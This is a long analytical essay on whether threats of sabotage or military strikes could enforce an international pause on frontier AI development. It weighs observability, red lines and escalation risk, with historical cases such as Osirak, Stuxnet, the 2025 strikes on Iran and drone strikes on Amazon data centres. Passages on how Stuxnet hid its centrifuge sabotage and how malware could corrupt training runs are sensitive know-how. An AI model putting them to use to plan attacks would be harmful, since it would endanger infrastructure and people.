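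Secret sabotage can slow an AI project, but a state that wants to change a rival's behaviour has to let the rival know who is threatening it and why. A government that does not know who damaged its data centre cannot tell whose demands it would have to meet to prevent another attack. It may also blame the wrong country.

For such a threat to work, the state making it must be able to see the rival's project, recognise when it has gone too far and disable it for long enough. The rival must believe that the state will carry out the threat if the project continues and leave it alone if it complies, and must expect to be better off stopping. These conditions condense the seven-point checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) and add the rival's trust that it will be left alone. The paper is by David Abecassis, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty.

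### Seeing a project that admits no inspectors

Without inspectors, other countries have to judge an outsider's progress from satellite photographs, trade records, informers and spies. Large training runs are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the example run on 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. But if methods kept improving threefold each year, the same run would need only 3,700 chips after three years. Those chips would use about five megawatts, no more than a large hospital, and would be much harder to find.

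The size of a data centre is also a poor guide to what its owner has achieved, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A better algorithm or a new way of using data can matter as much as more chips, and satellites can't detect either. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

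Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, perhaps too quickly for intelligence services to understand it and governments to respond. Work on superintelligence may be spread over many laboratories and other sites, and intelligence services would have to watch them all. A country outside the pause could release false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is. Espionage can itself cause a crisis, because a spy who learns how far a rival has got can usually steal its methods too.

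A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence, or it could attack a harmless project. For example, China might collect chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might take this for a secret training programme. Even quite good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose ten out of 100 suspicious projects are real bids, and an intelligence service raises the alarm for 80% of the real bids and 20% of the harmless projects. It would raise eight correct alarms and 18 false ones, so an alarm would be right only about 31% of the time.

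Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They expect inspections and other kinds of openness to reduce the danger. That is reasonable for two powers that both want to avoid a war, but an outsider that refuses inspectors has already rejected that approach.

Some countries are also easier to watch than others. AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax, while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government. China would probably have a good view of American progress if the United States stayed out of a pause, whereas the United States would know less about Chinese progress if China stayed out. The United States could test the models that Chinese companies publish, but the Chinese government could tell those companies to stop.

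### Which act crosses the line

Hendrycks has suggested an intelligence recursion as a line that no country should cross. His example is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He says this would probably take months to produce superintelligence and would be visible to other states.

MIRI considers this line much too late. If a recursion moved quickly, rivals would have little time to discover it, agree on a response and disable the project. AI research is also becoming automated gradually, so a developer could let its systems do slightly more of the work each month, and no single month would seem to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing".

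A government also cannot easily forbid only the dangerous skills, because a model that writes better software is usually better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less. A model's abilities can improve further after training, when users give it new tools.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving enough time to act. They also argue that a threat can deter a rival even if the line it must not cross is vague. American generals have suggested that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. Governments could make the line clearer by talking to each other, and could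 use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because AI research moves towards superintelligence gradually. Two governments could honestly disagree about when that progress had become intolerable, whereas everyone would recognise an attack that left millions of people without electricity, even if nobody had defined such an attack beforehand.

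MIRI would set the threshold for sabotage earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This would suit a pause well. A rule against training models above a certain size, or running a large data centre without inspectors, would spare other countries from having to guess what a developer intended and give them more time to respond. But they would have to threaten many projects that would never have produced superintelligence.

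An early line would also help with a circular problem in MAIM. Its proponents want to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections but, as MIRI points out, a government may need those inspections to tell when sabotage is justified. If the forbidden act is operating a large data centre without inspectors, a government can often see the violation from outside. It would still have to decide whether a refusal to admit inspectors was worth an attack.

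### Disabling a project for long enough

Sabotage could interrupt a training run, destroy chips or cut off a data centre's power. MIRI expects any of these to delay a programme rather than end it. Developers monitor training closely and keep earlier versions of a model, so they can go back to the last undamaged one. Someone would probably notice a cyberattack before it reached most of a country's hardware, because different organisations run that hardware on different systems. Abecassis often saw the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other in two tabletop exercises in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. The sabotage slowed both programmes without stopping either.

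Missiles would do more damage to each site, but there are many sites. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the industry is concentrated, with its most valuable chips in a small number of very large data centres. Both claims can be true, because an attacker might not need to hit hundreds of targets to delay the largest training run, but would probably need to hit that many to stop a country from starting another.

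They also argue that building better defences would take a lot of time, which developers could not spare in a race. This would be less true during a pause, because once the leaders have stopped, an outsider can spend a year dispersing its chips and improving its security without falling further behind. That year would still help the countries in the pause, because the outsider would be spending money and effort on defence.

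The value of a delay depends on how long the pause has to last. If the United States halted its frontier AI development, China might need about nine months to catch up, so an attack that set it back six months would extend this to about 15. Keeping a country outside the pause in the same place for ten years would take about 20 such successful attacks, and the country would be better prepared each time.

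### When a threat is worth carrying out

A rival is more likely to believe a threat if the state that makes it would gain by carrying it out. Suppose that a project, if left alone, has a probability p of ending in disaster for that state, either because the rival comes to dominate it or because nobody can control the AI. Count this disaster as a loss of 100. Sabotage has a probability s of preventing it and a probability w of starting a major war, which costs W. Other costs, such as lost trade and exposed spies, come to c. Sabotage is worth carrying out if:

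s × p × 100 > w × W + c

The left side is the loss the state can expect to avoid, and the right side is the loss it can expect to suffer. The table uses invented but plausible numbers and sets the loss from a major war at 150 because such a war could become nuclear.

| | Cyberattack on a nuclear power | Missile strike on a nuclear power | Missile strike on a weak state without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
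| Chance of preventing the disaster (s) | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of a major war (w) | 2% | 30% | 3% |
| Other costs (c) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Total expected cost | 5 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Worth carrying out if p is above | 17% | 71% | 11% |

If the intelligence service's alarms are right 31% of the time and every real bid would end in disaster, the expected loss from doing nothing after an alarm is 31, on a scale where disaster counts as 100. A cyberattack lowers the expected loss to about 27, including losses the attack itself causes, so it is worth carrying out. A missile strike on a nuclear power raises it to about 59. A rival that makes the same calculation would expect cyberattacks but would not believe a threat to launch missiles.

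If a cyberattack fails, a missile strike is still not worthwhile unless new evidence makes the project look more dangerous. This is a problem for the ladder of escalation, because a nuclear power that can protect itself against cyberattacks might decide to continue its project.

The result depends heavily on the risk of war. If a missile strike has a 10% chance of starting a major war instead of 30%, it is worthwhile when p is above 29%, so an alarm that is right 31% of the time would be just enough to justify a strike. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and a leader who guesses wrongly could start a nuclear war.

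Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar view without numbers. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. In the example, such evidence could push p above 71%.

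Even a cyberattack may be riskier than assumed in the table. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat to show that a vague warning can work. If such a threat deters China from attacking the American power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres.

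In a later essay, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely MAIM is to work against the United States. The estimate has three parts:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks.
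- If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war.

Multiplying these percentages gives about 25%. Delaney treats the three judgements as largely independent, though China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit back. These figures are one researcher's opinion, but they show how quickly the odds fall when several uncertain things all have to happen.

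China's leaders would also have to believe in the danger, and they don't seem to at present. Mazarr writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting gradual competition, with no moment of defeat approaching. Chan's account of Chinese policymakers agrees with this.

### Whether the rival is better off stopping

A government may believe a threat of sabotage and still ignore it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country that stops its AI project loses about as much as it would if a rival sabotaged the project. The country may as well continue and hope to succeed.

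Suppose that success is worth 100 to the rival, that sabotage would destroy an investment of 10, and that sabotage works 70% of the time. If the rival continues, its expected payoff is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23. If it stops and gets nothing in return, its payoff is zero. Sabotage would have to work more than about 91% of the time for stopping to be the better choice.

The threatening state can change this calculation by threatening further damage as punishment, such as an attack on other industries. In the example, the rival would stop if sabotage came with further damage worth at least 33. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the act succeeds. MIRI fears that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, because sabotage alone could not reliably stop a project, and punishment is more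 likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if a rival refuses to stop. The rival may choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and it has to spend money on protection. If it continues to hide its project and ignores every warning, other states learn something about its intentions. But making an outsider's programme slower or more careful is not enough for a pause if the programme still goes past the frontier.

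A reward for stopping could work as well as a punishment. In the example, trade, chips or access to AI services worth more than 23 would be enough, with no risk of war. The rewards in a treaty therefore matter even to a government that is prepared to use force.

The rival also has to trust that it will be safe if it stops. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a warning to stop or be shot works only if the person who stops will not be shot anyway. Suppose the rival in the example sees a 30% chance that the other side will exploit its restraint to dominate it, and counts that as a loss of 100. Stopping is then worth −30, and the reward would have to exceed 53. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that war to prevent a rival from building advanced AI is especially plausible if the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate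 others with it.

Delaney considers ways to make such a promise believable. For example, the United States could write into the rules for its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments. But it might refuse to accept such a strict limit, and once it had superintelligence, other countries could no longer force it to keep its promise.

A government that has already paused has an advantage here, because it asks others to do only what it has done itself. China would still have reason to distrust an American pause, because American laboratories have far more computing power and could start training again within months. Beijing would probably want inspectors in American data centres before it stopped. A joint halt could at least make it easier for either side's leaders to give in, since they could say they had stopped because of the danger from AI and not because of a threat.

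### Resilience instead of threats

RAND researchers have since proposed strategies that rely much less on threats. In early 2026 Mazarr suggested that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Under his plan, the United States would improve its intelligence, keep up with its rivals in AI, and disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. It would also prepare society for AI-assisted cyberattacks and terrorism.

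The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and in some fields before others. No country would then suddenly be able to dominate the rest, and rivals would have less reason to attack. Delaney notes that if progress is very fast, rivals may not notice in time, while if it is slow, they may be able to keep up or steal the leader's models. MAIM is most relevant between these extremes, when a country can see that it is about to fall far behind and still has time to act.

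*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a tougher AI industry and defences against new AI-enabled weapons. It explicitly does not try to limit the pace of AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja warned in 2025 that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would invite panic.

These strategies might reduce the risk of war between the United States and China, but they would make it harder to enforce a pause. If a country outside the pause protects its data centres as Mazarr recommends for the United States, sabotage is less likely to work. And a country that has promised not to attack other AI programmes can only offer rewards, restrict trade or restart its own programme.

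MAIM works better if rivals can watch and disrupt each other's laboratories, and Delaney suggests that its supporters might therefore choose not to build the strongest possible cyberdefences. But weak security would help a country outside the pause steal models and methods from a leader that had halted. The countries in the pause would therefore need strong security at home while hoping that the outsider's stayed weak.

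### Threatening an outsider during a pause

If the United States paused and China did not, Washington would be threatening a nuclear power whose AI programme it could not see clearly. China would probably believe a threat of covert cyberattacks, but not a threat to bomb its data centres while its AI was still behind. The bombing threat would become more believable as China approached the frontier, but Washington would then have less time to act.

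The United States could also threaten to restart its own AI development. This is more credible than a threat of missile strikes, because restarting carries no immediate risk of war and American companies would welcome it. The threat would work only if China preferred a joint pause to a race, and carrying it out would end the American pause.

If the United States refused to stop, China would be threatening a more advanced rival, which is close to the situation MAIM's proponents describe. Delaney's 25% applies to this case. Middle powers such as Japan or Germany, which rely on American protection, could not credibly threaten to attack American data centres. Russia, by contrast, has nuclear weapons and little prospect of competing in AI. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that it might even prefer war to falling hopelessly behind.

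A medium-sized country outside the pause and without nuclear weapons would be much easier to deter if the United States and China acted together. It would have fewer data centres to watch and disable, and it could not threaten comparable retaliation. With few chips, it would probably need well over a year to reach the level at which the leading countries had paused, so the two powers would have time to try trade pressure and incentives before sabotage.

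In the table, a missile strike on a weak state is worthwhile if the state's project has more than an 11% chance of causing a disaster. This low threshold is also a danger. A government that followed it exactly could attack nine projects to prevent one disaster. In response, some other middle-sized states might seek a nuclear-armed protector or try to build nuclear weapons. If China or Russia promised to defend the targeted state, the risk of a major war could quickly become as high as in a strike on a nuclear power.

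Some countries with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea and Pakistan, have few AI chips, so chip controls would be a safer way to hold back their AI programmes than threats of force.

If a small country hosts data centres run by American or Chinese companies, the United States or China could usually order its own companies to stop. A threat of sabotage would therefore matter only if the host government seized a data centre and found engineers to run it. Other countries would know exactly where the data centre was because their own companies had built it, and they could cut off its spare parts and software support before considering an attack.

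## What past sabotage and air strikes achieved

No country is publicly known to have attacked another's AI programme to slow it down. But governments have attacked nuclear programmes since 1942, and those cases are the best evidence of how much time an attack can gain and how the target responds. Both kinds of programme need rare equipment housed in a few large buildings. Iranian drones also damaged three commercial data centres in March 2026, which provides some evidence of how well such buildings survive an attack.

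Estimating how long an attack delayed a program requires guessing what would have happened without it. Experts who agree on the damage can therefore disagree widely about the delay, as they still do about a reactor that Israel bombed in 1981.

### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used to make a nuclear bomb. Israel tried sabotage first. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that Israeli agents damaged two reactor cores with explosives at a French factory in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun to operate. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi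 soldiers and a French civilian.

Supporters of the strike note that Iraq had no bomb when it went to war over Kuwait ten years later. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the strike delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett, who in Reiter's view makes the best argued defence of the strike, says it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion, proved too difficult.

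Reiter doubts that the Osirak reactor would have given Iraq a bomb. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that Osirak could make 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, making enough for one bomb would have taken between seven and a half months and five years. Tamsett assumed a higher rate of 25 kilograms a year. French technicians worked at the site every day, and Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to get enough plutonium for one weapon. France would probably have noticed and stopped supplying fuel.

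After the raid, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to work on a secret weapons programme, which Jafar eventually ran. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors confirm that the reactor was gone. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994.

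Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the attack on the Osirak reactor set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

Much of the dispute is about whether Iraq had a weapons programme for the raid to delay. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and a former inspector accuse of exaggerating. The Iraqi scientists whom Lewis (2005) cites all say the covert enrichment effort began just days after the raid, but they had reason to make their earlier work look harmless. American officials suspected early on that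 the raid might backfire. According to The Independent (2021), State Department officials correctly predicted in a classified assessment that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

The fighting did not spread. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back at the time. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in revenge, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help.

If China reacted to an attack as Iraq did, its companies would probably stop publishing their models and research papers just when the countries in the pause needed to know how long the damage would last.

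### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. The United States and Israel reportedly wrote Stuxnet together, though neither has officially admitted it.

The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the malware had to travel on USB sticks or contractors' laptops. It interfered with motors only where it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motor drives. There it raised the motors' frequency from about 1,064 hertz to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, and about four weeks later it slowed them to 2 hertz for 50 minutes. It hid these changes from the operators, who had reason to blame faulty parts.

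Natanz had about 8,700 centrifuges in late 2009, and inspectors' reports indicate that Iran replaced about 1,000 of them over the next few months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, concluded in December 2010 that Stuxnet was a plausible cause. Some of the machines would have failed anyway. Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of its centrifuges each year, or roughly 800, according to Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014).

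Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment programme range from almost no time to two years. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, writing in the RUSI Journal in 2013, found the evidence inconclusive because Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the same period. Natanz also produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Production might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but the malware didn't stop the programme, and by 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

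Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, but it did invest in its own hackers. American officials blamed it for attacks on US bank websites between 2011 and 2013, and for malware that erased data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. Sanctions and other cyberattacks on Iran may have contributed to its decision to invest in hackers as much as Stuxnet did.

Secret sabotage of an AI training run could work in a similar way. If malware slightly corrupts the calculations and engineers take a month to notice, they lose a month of training and have to work out which saved version of the model is still sound. But the method depends on secrecy. A Belarusian security company identified Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz, and from then on Iran knew what to look for.

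### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 bombs of almost 14 tonnes each on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. A submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

American and international officials disagreed about how long the damage would last:

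- President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the main sites.
- A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put the delay at a few months.
- CIA director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.
- The Pentagon said in early July that the programme was one to two years behind, probably closer to two.
- Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

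Some of these estimates are compatible, because a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds a whole industry. The people who ordered the strikes also had reason to describe them as a success.

None of the estimates shows what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% normally used in weapons. By the IAEA's yardstick, this was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. A few vehicles can carry the whole stock in cylinders. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and inspectors left the country. At the end of the year they still had not returned to the bombed enrichment sites, so they could not say where the uranium was.

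The fighting spread but ended quickly. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and Iranian authorities reported more than 1,000 deaths in Iran. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire began the next day.

Before the June 2025 strikes, Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy expected Iran to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites, which might require more strikes in the following months and years. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. That campaign went well beyond nuclear sites, so it is weak evidence of how fast Iran was rebuilding. But the 2025 strikes had brought only eight months of relative peace, and this time Iran also retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases.

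### When governments attack nuclear programmes

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for patterns across many attacks in two studies. The first, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), lists the occasions between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps then used statistics to find what distinguished these cases from the many in which nobody considered an attack.

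Three things made an attack or serious plans for one more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target, and opposed foreign policies. In the published version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), the estimated effect of past conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers obtained the same figures in 2020 by running the original code on the original data. This rules out a calculation error but does not test whether the list of cases is right.

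The studies found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. Individual decisions suggest that it sometimes did. Fuhrmann's later survey describes several plans that leaders dropped:

- John F. Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, with options that included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. The United States held back partly because of the military costs, and China tested a bomb in 1964.
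- Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared condemnation.
- George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007, expecting "severe blowback". Israel bombed it alone.

The statistics cover so few attacks that they could easily miss an effect of this kind. They also leave out countries that already have nuclear weapons, where the fear of retaliation should be greatest.

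The theory has a fairly good record on Iran, although *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) wrongly considered an attack unlikely. It did so partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. By the time Israel attacked in June 2025, the two had exchanged strikes twice in 2024. The United States and China also partly meet the theory's conditions, since they fought each other in Korea and China has an autocratic government.

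### How much time the attacks gained

The second study examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. Strikes in peacetime had delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Strikes during a war had achieved less, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann's survey includes these cases:

| Target | Damage | What happened next | Setting |
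|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Bombing in 1943 set production back by a few months | Germany tried to ship the equipment home, and saboteurs sank the ferry | World war |
| Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr, from 1984 | Repeated damage | Iran finished it decades later with Russian help | War with Iraq |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | Heavy damage to some plants, none to others the attackers did not know about | UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the rest | Gulf War |
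| Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, 2007 | Heavy damage | Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate | Peacetime |

Fuhrmann and Kreps give two reasons why Israel did better in Iraq and Syria: each country had concentrated its nuclear work in one place, and an attack can deter foreign suppliers, as when France declined to rebuild Osirak. Iran had many sites by 2012, and enough engineers to repair them without much foreign help.

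They also noted that attacks delayed a programme most when they came long before it could produce a bomb, which is when international law offers the least justification for them. In a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer argues that a country at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and an attack may persuade its divided leaders that they need the weapon.

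Sixteen attacks are a small sample, and several hit the same country or even the same plant. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so an attack on a harder target would probably achieve less than the average.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a new campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing company. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. About 60 AWS services in the region failed, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and customers including banks, payment companies and food delivery services had outages.

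The drone attacks on AWS data centres in the Middle East caused structural damage and cut power, and in some places water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) could not establish at the time whether Iran had targeted AWS deliberately. Iran later threatened other data centres in the region.

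AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that if one zone fails, the others should keep working. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026), and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months later.

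On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. The company promised updates on the Emirates in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no date for fully restoring service in either country. The continuing war probably slowed the repairs. However, Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world and buys very large numbers of servers, so a less wealthy owner might have needed longer.

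Most customers lost much less than Amazon did. They restored backups or copied the data they could still reach, and moved their work to AWS data centres in other countries. The strikes put buildings out of use for more than half a year, but much of the computing continued elsewhere.

Emirati officials have since raised the possibility of underground data centres, and air defences near the sites are another option. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but by September it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tom's Hardware cites. The delay may have other causes, but if fear of drones contributed, the strikes discouraged new construction as well as damaging existing buildings. During a pause, a small host country whose data centres look unsafe would attract fewer foreign laboratories that want to escape the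 halt.

The strikes came in the middle of a war, so they give no indication of whether bombing a data centre would start one.

### How AI differs from a nuclear programme

A large data centre is easier to find and damage than an enrichment plant. At 2025 prices, one with 100,000 H100s contains more than $3 billion worth of chips, and the drones that hit AWS probably cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Iran could put Fordow inside a mountain because centrifuges take up little space and use little electricity. A large data centre needs much more electricity and cooling, but if better training methods reduced the number of chips needed, a country outside the pause could bury a smaller one.

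The AI model that all this equipment produces is much harder to destroy. A model with a trillion weights (its internal numbers), at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. To continue training it, a developer also needs some working data, which is several times larger but still easy to store. Iran's missing uranium was also small enough to hide, but only one copy of it existed. The AWS customers who permanently lost their data had kept it in one place, which AI developers are unlikely to do.

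An outsider also needs somewhere to run the copied model. Most AWS customers could move because they needed few machines and Amazon had spare ones in other countries. A frontier training run can move only if the developer can use another large cluster. China could free one up by taking chips from companies that use them to answer customers' questions. A middle-sized state with a single large data centre would need somebody abroad to rent it the chips.

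How long the damage lasts depends mainly on how quickly the outsider can replace its chips. Suppose an attack destroys 100,000 H100s. A middle-sized state that smuggled in 48,000 a year would need just over two years to replace them. At its 2026 rate, Huawei produces that much computing power in about six weeks, or ten weeks if it has only Chinese-made memory. China would also have to repair or replace the building, the cooling and the power supply, and the AWS case suggests this could take much longer than making the chips.

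Losing one site would hardly affect China's research as a whole. The 100,000 chips are less than 4% of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. Gan's model assumes diminishing returns to computing power, so losing them would slow Chinese research by about 2%, and losing half of all that computing power would slow it by only 29%. The attack would set back the largest training run more if it destroyed the only cluster that could handle it.

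A delay of a year or two would matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme that lasts decades, because it would more than double the roughly nine months that China might need to catch up if the United States halted frontier development. But an attack would be unlikely to delay China that long, because it already has the engineers, factories and spare chips to rebuild. According to Braut-Hegghammer's brief, attacks are most likely to strengthen leaders' determination in countries that have mastered the technology, and China resembles such a country.

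A middle-sized state is closer to Iraq or Syria. It would probably have one or two important sites and depend on foreign suppliers. If those suppliers refused to replace destroyed chips, an attack could stop its AI development for years. Because of that dependence, denying it chips might be enough without an attack. As in the paradox Fuhrmann and Kreps describe, an attack would work best while the state had only one large data centre, but the evidence that it was building anything dangerous would also be weakest then.

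Past attacks on nuclear sites offer little guidance on attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but decided against it. The only attack on a nuclear-armed country's facilities in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's attempt to hit Israel's Dimona site in 1991 with missiles, which landed nowhere near it. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a country's risk of being attacked rises as it approaches its first nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. China already has nuclear weapons, so a government that wanted to bomb Chinese data centres would have no successful precedent to rely on.

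## How an attack on an AI programme could lead to war

A government might deliberately start a war over AI because it expects to be much weaker once its rival has better AI. A limited attack, such as the sabotage of a data centre, could also lead to war through a series of reactions that neither side had planned.

### Why a state might prefer to fight now

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its position to get worse. In the years before 1914, the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted an early war with Russia because he expected its army to become too strong within a few years. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War.

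War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may still fail to reach one. A rising state can promise to treat its rival fairly, but nobody can force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

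Suppose two states share influence and security worth 100, and one is declining relative to the other. Today the declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 20, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to it. Once its rival has much better AI, its chance of winning drops to 10%. Fighting would then be worth −10, so the declining state would have to accept whatever the rival chose to leave it, perhaps nothing. Both would do better than in a war today if the rival could bind itself to leave the declining state 35. Without such a guarantee, the declining state attacks, because it expects 30 from fighting now and close to zero from waiting.

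Nuclear weapons change the result. If a nuclear war means a loss of 150, fighting now is worth −100, which is worse than losing everything. But a leader may expect an attack on a few data centres to stay limited. Take the earlier example of a missile strike on a nuclear power, with a 70% chance of success and a 30% risk of major war. If success preserves the attacker's present share of 50, the strike is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 150 = −10. If the risk of war is 20% and the chance of success is still 70%, the strike is worth +5. A government could therefore decide to attack because it slightly underestimated the risk.

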